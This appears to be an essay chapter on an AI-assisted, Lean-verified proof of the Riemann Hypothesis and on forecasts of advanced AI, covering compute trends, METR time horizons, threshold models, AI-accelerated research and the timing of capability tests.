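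By his account, he chose the direction and Claude carried it much further than he could have. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof was joint work, and Claude contributed more than a fast assistant would have. Mathematicians working without a model had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and there are no reports of a model proving it without a mathematician.

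On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They checked four things:

1. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
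3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Two of those checkers are formally proven never to accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) and Michael Rubinstein (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. People rarely check a human proof this thoroughly.

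### What a proof that nobody has read says about human limits

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. An enormous logical proof used to be intelligible too, because no mathematician could produce one without first understanding the main ideas. They concluded that AI had supplied an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

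Other mathematicians make related complaints. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread view that the real goal was always human understanding, and that proofs were a stand-in for it. He proposes giving academic credit for good explanations. In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new. She criticises OpenAI for spreading 372 results over 719 documents without proper attribution.

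These are good reasons to want more from AI mathematics, but they do not weaken the results as evidence of superhuman ability, because the machines helped establish facts that people had failed to establish. They also raise the question of whether people cannot understand the Riemann proof or have not had the time.

Much of the proof's length had nothing to do with human limits. Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the true figure was about 60,000, and that Alpöge expected most of it to be unnecessary. Jay (2026) adds in a Chinese news report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds tools, including established theories that nobody had yet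 written in Lean.

Volunteers tried to trim the proof with automatic tools, but they could remove at most about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite they had made with Claude. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. A second edition, meant for human readers, has about 300,000 lines.

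Someone reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than eight years to read the original and about two weeks to read the short version. Jay scales down the 250,000 pages in proportion and estimates that a written version of the short proof would have fewer than 1,300 pages. The same calculation with Alpöge's corrected figure gives only about 310. Both numbers are probably too low, because compact code fits more into each line, but they are in the range of a long human proof.

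The mathematics is still hard. A number theorist quoted in the Quanta report says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people know all of that. Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had used three companies' models to write a 265-page guide to the proof, but nobody understood the whole argument. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright, and he describes it as a working draft.

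This fits the limits of time and memory better than it fits Colin McGinn's idea that some things are closed to human minds, because the proof uses concepts that people invented and a specialist can follow any single step. It is also compatible with David Deutsch's view that people can understand any explanation, given enough time and help. A mathematician's working memory and lifespan no longer limit which proofs can exist, only which ones people can understand.

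A short, well-written proof that specialists still could not follow after years of study, even with a machine to answer their questions, would be better evidence for a deeper limit. If graduate students are learning the Riemann proof in 2035, the machine will have been ahead only in speed. Work on the Euler equations is an encouraging precedent. Buckmaster called the first AI proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that by November Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had used AI to write a human-readable proof of a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

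The computer checks only the code, so the readable proof may differ from the one it verified. Torres describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The theorem still holds, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written version. But a mathematician who studied the written version carefully could learn an argument that no machine had verified.

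### Uneven results within mathematics

Models were already doing original mathematics in 2025, but very unevenly. AlphaEvolve failed to match the best known result on eight of its 67 problems, and Tao cautioned that the models' successes were scattered among a great many unreported failures. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that the models' errors were strange, because hardly anyone with mathematical training would make so many basic mistakes and also come up with subtle, original and correct ideas.

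People could still get good results from such a model by checking its work. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on an optimisation problem that had been open for 42 years. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct partial results that looked useful. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the good parts and fed them back. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and of the full result a few days later. By August 2026 Claude's subagents were checking one another's work on the zeta function, so the model could fail many times without taking up an expert's time.

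Errors still get through. Huiberts writes that OpenAI's October release contains mistakes serious enough to justify a retraction. But models have become useful for finding errors in human work. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

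Claude also underestimated what it could do. Anthropic reports that Claude was at first sceptical that it could make meaningful progress on the zeta function, and that Sumner's encouragement seems to have helped. Mowshowitz describes a later case in which someone asked Claude how likely an effort like Alpöge's was to succeed within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05 per cent and called any figure above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its biggest mistake was overlooking the possibility that the person was asking because the proof already existed.

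## How each claim changes forecasts of advanced AI

Computing resources are easier to extrapolate than the date of a particular proof, so many forecasts of advanced AI start from them. Genewein and colleagues use effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, and multiply three trends from the past decade. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have achieved the same results with about a third of the compute:

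1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year and warn that the true figure could be much larger or smaller. One estimate they cite puts the gain from algorithms alone at sixfold a year. At a steady tenfold, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. Other assumptions change that date considerably:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow by a factor of ten billion |
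|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5-fold | 7.4 |
| All three trends continue | 11.25-fold | 9.5 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 15.3 |
| Only hardware keeps improving | 1.5-fold | 57 |

Researchers estimate the gain from better algorithms by measuring how much less compute it takes to repeat an old result. The same improvements may help less with tasks no model has done before.

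The effect of this growth in compute depends on the premises about headroom, scaling and foresight. If scaling works and researchers can foresee its results, they can extrapolate the trend to human level and beyond. If they can't foresee its results, they won't know in advance how much scaling it takes to reach human level. If scaling stops working, progress levels off no matter how much compute companies add.

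### Extending a line to human level

Suppose a model's score on a broad test rises by b points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A model that scores s today will match a human score of h after

(h − s)/(b × g) years

On an invented test, let today's best model score 50, the median person 60 and the best experts 80. If b is 5 and g is 1, the model will pass the median person in two years and the best experts in six. Other slopes and growth rates give these waiting times, in years, for passing the best experts:

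| Points per tenfold increase | 4.5-fold growth a year | Tenfold growth a year | 22.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.3 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3 | 2.2 |

Two forecasters could agree about today's score and about what counts as human level, and still give dates 13 years apart.

In the central case, the model takes four years to get from the median person's level to that of the best experts. The research group AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to superhuman, and Go programs about 30 years. Programs that classify the photographs in ImageNet took only about three years to go from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's. All of these took far longer than the month in which a machine might pass from the village idiot to Einstein, but recent progress in mathematics has been much faster than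 progress in chess was. Models went from a contest for school students to a joint proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

Many forecasters instead extrapolate the trend in "time horizon", a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

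METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times per task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and H the time horizon, the curve has roughly the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/H)^k)

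where k sets the steepness. With k = 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In April 2025, OpenAI's new model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20, but Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, already thought the forecast much too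 low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The doubling time matters more to a forecast than the exact horizon. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, a model would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would move the date to mid-2028.

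ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that shift would move a forecast date by only about five months.

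Other criticisms concern the tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's suite took people 30 seconds or less. Very long tasks are much rarer, as Cotra notes, so a few of them strongly influence the estimates for the newest models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth was easier than the graph suggests, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the trend line.

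The biggest doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Its two-hour tasks are matched to what a new employee could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He used the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes.

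If the horizon for real work were 33 times shorter but doubled at the same rate, it would be five doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of less than two years. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, and slower growth would push the forecast date back by far more.

METR has tried to narrow this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports an updated evaluation which, according to Newsroom America, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical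 arguments. A forecast based on software tasks may therefore give roughly the right date for AI that can do software work, but much too early a date for AI that can choose a research direction.

### A threshold that nobody can see

Under the strong form of the emergence claim, forecasters cannot extrapolate from the scores of small models, because those models score zero and a model suddenly passes human level at some unknown scale. Forecasters can still assign probabilities to when this will happen. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The threshold then has a 10 per cent chance of being crossed in each of the next ten years.

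If several years pass without a crossing, the threshold must lie in the part of the range that remains. After n quiet years, the chance of a crossing in the next year is

1/(10 − n)

Suppose advanced AI is certain to arrive within ten years, and each year is equally likely. The chance that it arrives in the next year starts at 1/10, rises to 1/9 after one quiet year and 1/8 after two, and reaches 1/2 after eight. The same happens when turning over ten cards to find the only ace, since each card that isn't the ace makes the next one more likely to be. It is therefore backwards to treat the eight quiet years as evidence that nothing will happen, provided that arrival within the ten years really is certain.

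Faster growth in compute covers the range sooner. The chance of reaching the threshold in the first year is 6.5 per cent if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and 13.5 per cent if it grows 22.5-fold. A reliable warning test would also change the forecast. If it could detect a threshold up to half an order of magnitude ahead, or about a threefold increase in compute, and found nothing, the chance for the next year would fall from 10 per cent to about 5.

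The even spread over ten orders of magnitude is a simplifying assumption, and nobody has measured anything like it for human-level AI. Developers also get more warning of real abilities than this forecast allows for. For example, when van Adrichem and colleagues gave small models hints, they found differences that the ordinary test had missed. The forecast is most useful for abilities that developers cannot test in small models.

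### A ceiling at human level

The cards may contain no ace. Let q be the probability that the current path, larger networks with the training that developers now add, never goes beyond human level. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the ten years as before, then after n quiet years

chance of "never on this path" = q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − n/10))

With q at 30 per cent, the chance of a crossing within ten years falls from 100 to 70 per cent, and each year's share from 10 to 7. Every quiet year then raises the chance of "never" as well as the chance of a crossing in the next year:

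| Quiet years so far | "Never", if q is 30% | Crossing next year, if q is 30% | "Never", if q is 70% | Crossing next year, if q is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 7% | 70% | 3% |
| 5 | 46% | 11% | 82% | 3.5% |
| 9 | 81% | 19% | 96% | 4% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Past growth is a poor guide to q. A curve that will level off can look exponential at first, and METR notes that small differences in early data can then imply very different ceilings. METR has seen no evidence that time horizons are slowing down, but we can't tell from this where they would level off if they did slow.

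Machines already outperform the best people in games and parts of mathematics, so a ceiling at human level could now apply only to other kinds of work. It is most likely for tasks that require judgement, since models still do worse than people on some of them and computers can't check the answers. Even for those tasks, Genewein and colleagues think groups of AI systems are unlikely to plateau near human level, because they can be copied and work quickly. If the current path never leads beyond human level, researchers could still find another method that does.

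Many experts would have chosen a high value for q in 2025. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, published a survey that March in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield human-level AI. Because that figure is a share of people, it can't be used directly as q. If those 76 per cent each gave scaling a 20 per cent chance and everyone else gave it 70, the average chance would be 32 per cent, and q would be 68. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" include the reinforcement learning that has since contributed so much.

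Wording also affects the dates that surveys produce. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance of machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. When researchers were asked the same question about tasks a year earlier, the date was 2060. These surveys are better evidence of how unsettled expert opinion was than of any particular date, and they predate the mathematical results of 2026.

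### What could slow the growth

Spending is the easiest of the three trends to doubt, because its growth has to slow at some point. If companies started from $100 billion a year and increased spending 2.5-fold annually, they would pass the present annual output of the whole world within eight years. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year, and the smooth forecast for passing the best experts would lengthen from six years to about nine.

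Data could run short as well. Hardware and spending together increase actual compute about 3.75-fold a year. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, extra compute is best divided equally between larger models and more data, so the data would have to nearly double each year, growing about 740-fold in ten years. People do not write that much new text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could generate their own data by acting in simulations and in the real world, which should work best where a computer can check the results.

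Research also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's growing contribution to research and the growing effort that each advance requires. Suppose AI increases the amount of research by 50 per cent a year. After ten years, progress will be about twice as fast as at the start if the effort per advance grows by 40 per cent a year, but about half as fast if it grows by 60 per cent. In the first year the two cases differ by only about 13 per cent, which forecasters could easily miss.

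### When AI does the research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on which side is ahead. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

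The conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, as Ho and colleagues did. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), progress on this index had sped up 1.9-fold, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of the public models alone could also reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores are hard to explain this way.

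METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80 per cent figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

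Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps. These models brought a single jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before. In July, METR (2026) estimated how Anthropic's eightfold increase in code written per day affected its researchers' overall output. In one simple economic model, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much overall. Output more than doubled in every model METR tried. But researchers also need computers to run experiments, so doubling their output may not double the rate of progress.

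If progress were twice as fast, the six-year forecast would fall to three years. If the pace doubled every year, with twice the old rate in the first year and four times in the second, the same progress would take two years. In the hidden-threshold forecast, doubling the growth of effective compute would raise the first year's chance from 10 to 20 per cent. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extrapolates a compounding acceleration further and reaches superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls the extrapolation naive.

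The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

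Naam had argued against such forecasts in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to accelerate. In a simple model of this, each doubling of AI's capability makes the next doubling take twice as much research. If better AI also doubled the pace of research, the next doubling would take as long as the last, and the process would just sustain itself. If AI supplied only a tenth to a fifth of a doubling, the pace of research would rise by 7 to 15 per cent, and the next doubling would take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long unless the company added people or computers.

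Naam also wrote that the data showed no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding six weeks later weakens that point but does not refute the main argument, because AI can double the pace of research without sustaining further increases. Settling the question would require observing whether progress keeps speeding up when a company stops adding computers and staff. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next.

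### What each forecast means for testing

If progress is smooth, developers can schedule tests by effective compute. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues gave warning over a two- to fourfold increase in compute, or about four to seven months if compute grows tenfold a year. At twice that pace, the warning period would be two to four months. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, so testing would take up more of the warning period as growth sped up.

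If the threshold is hidden, that is a reason to increase compute in smaller steps. A developer who increases effective compute tenfold in one training run has a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold during that run. A developer who stops to test after each 26 per cent increase reaches the same tenfold increase in ten steps. The total risk is the same, but the tests can catch the new ability soon after it appears. Good results on earlier models would be no reason to skip a test. The developer would also have to test before using the model internally, since an ability that matters for AI research has effects long before any public release.

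Anthropic's experience shows how late a warning can come. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Early that month, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, the company said that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Measuring the speed of progress takes months of data, so developers also need tests that a single new model can trigger.

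A ceiling at human level would make testing new models less urgent, but developers could easily mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the model. METR's suite stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours while models were still improving. When people score the answers, as in METR's judgement tasks, they may fail to recognise an answer better than their own. Testers could avoid this by asking models to predict the results of experiments nobody has run yet, and scoring the predictions when the results come in.
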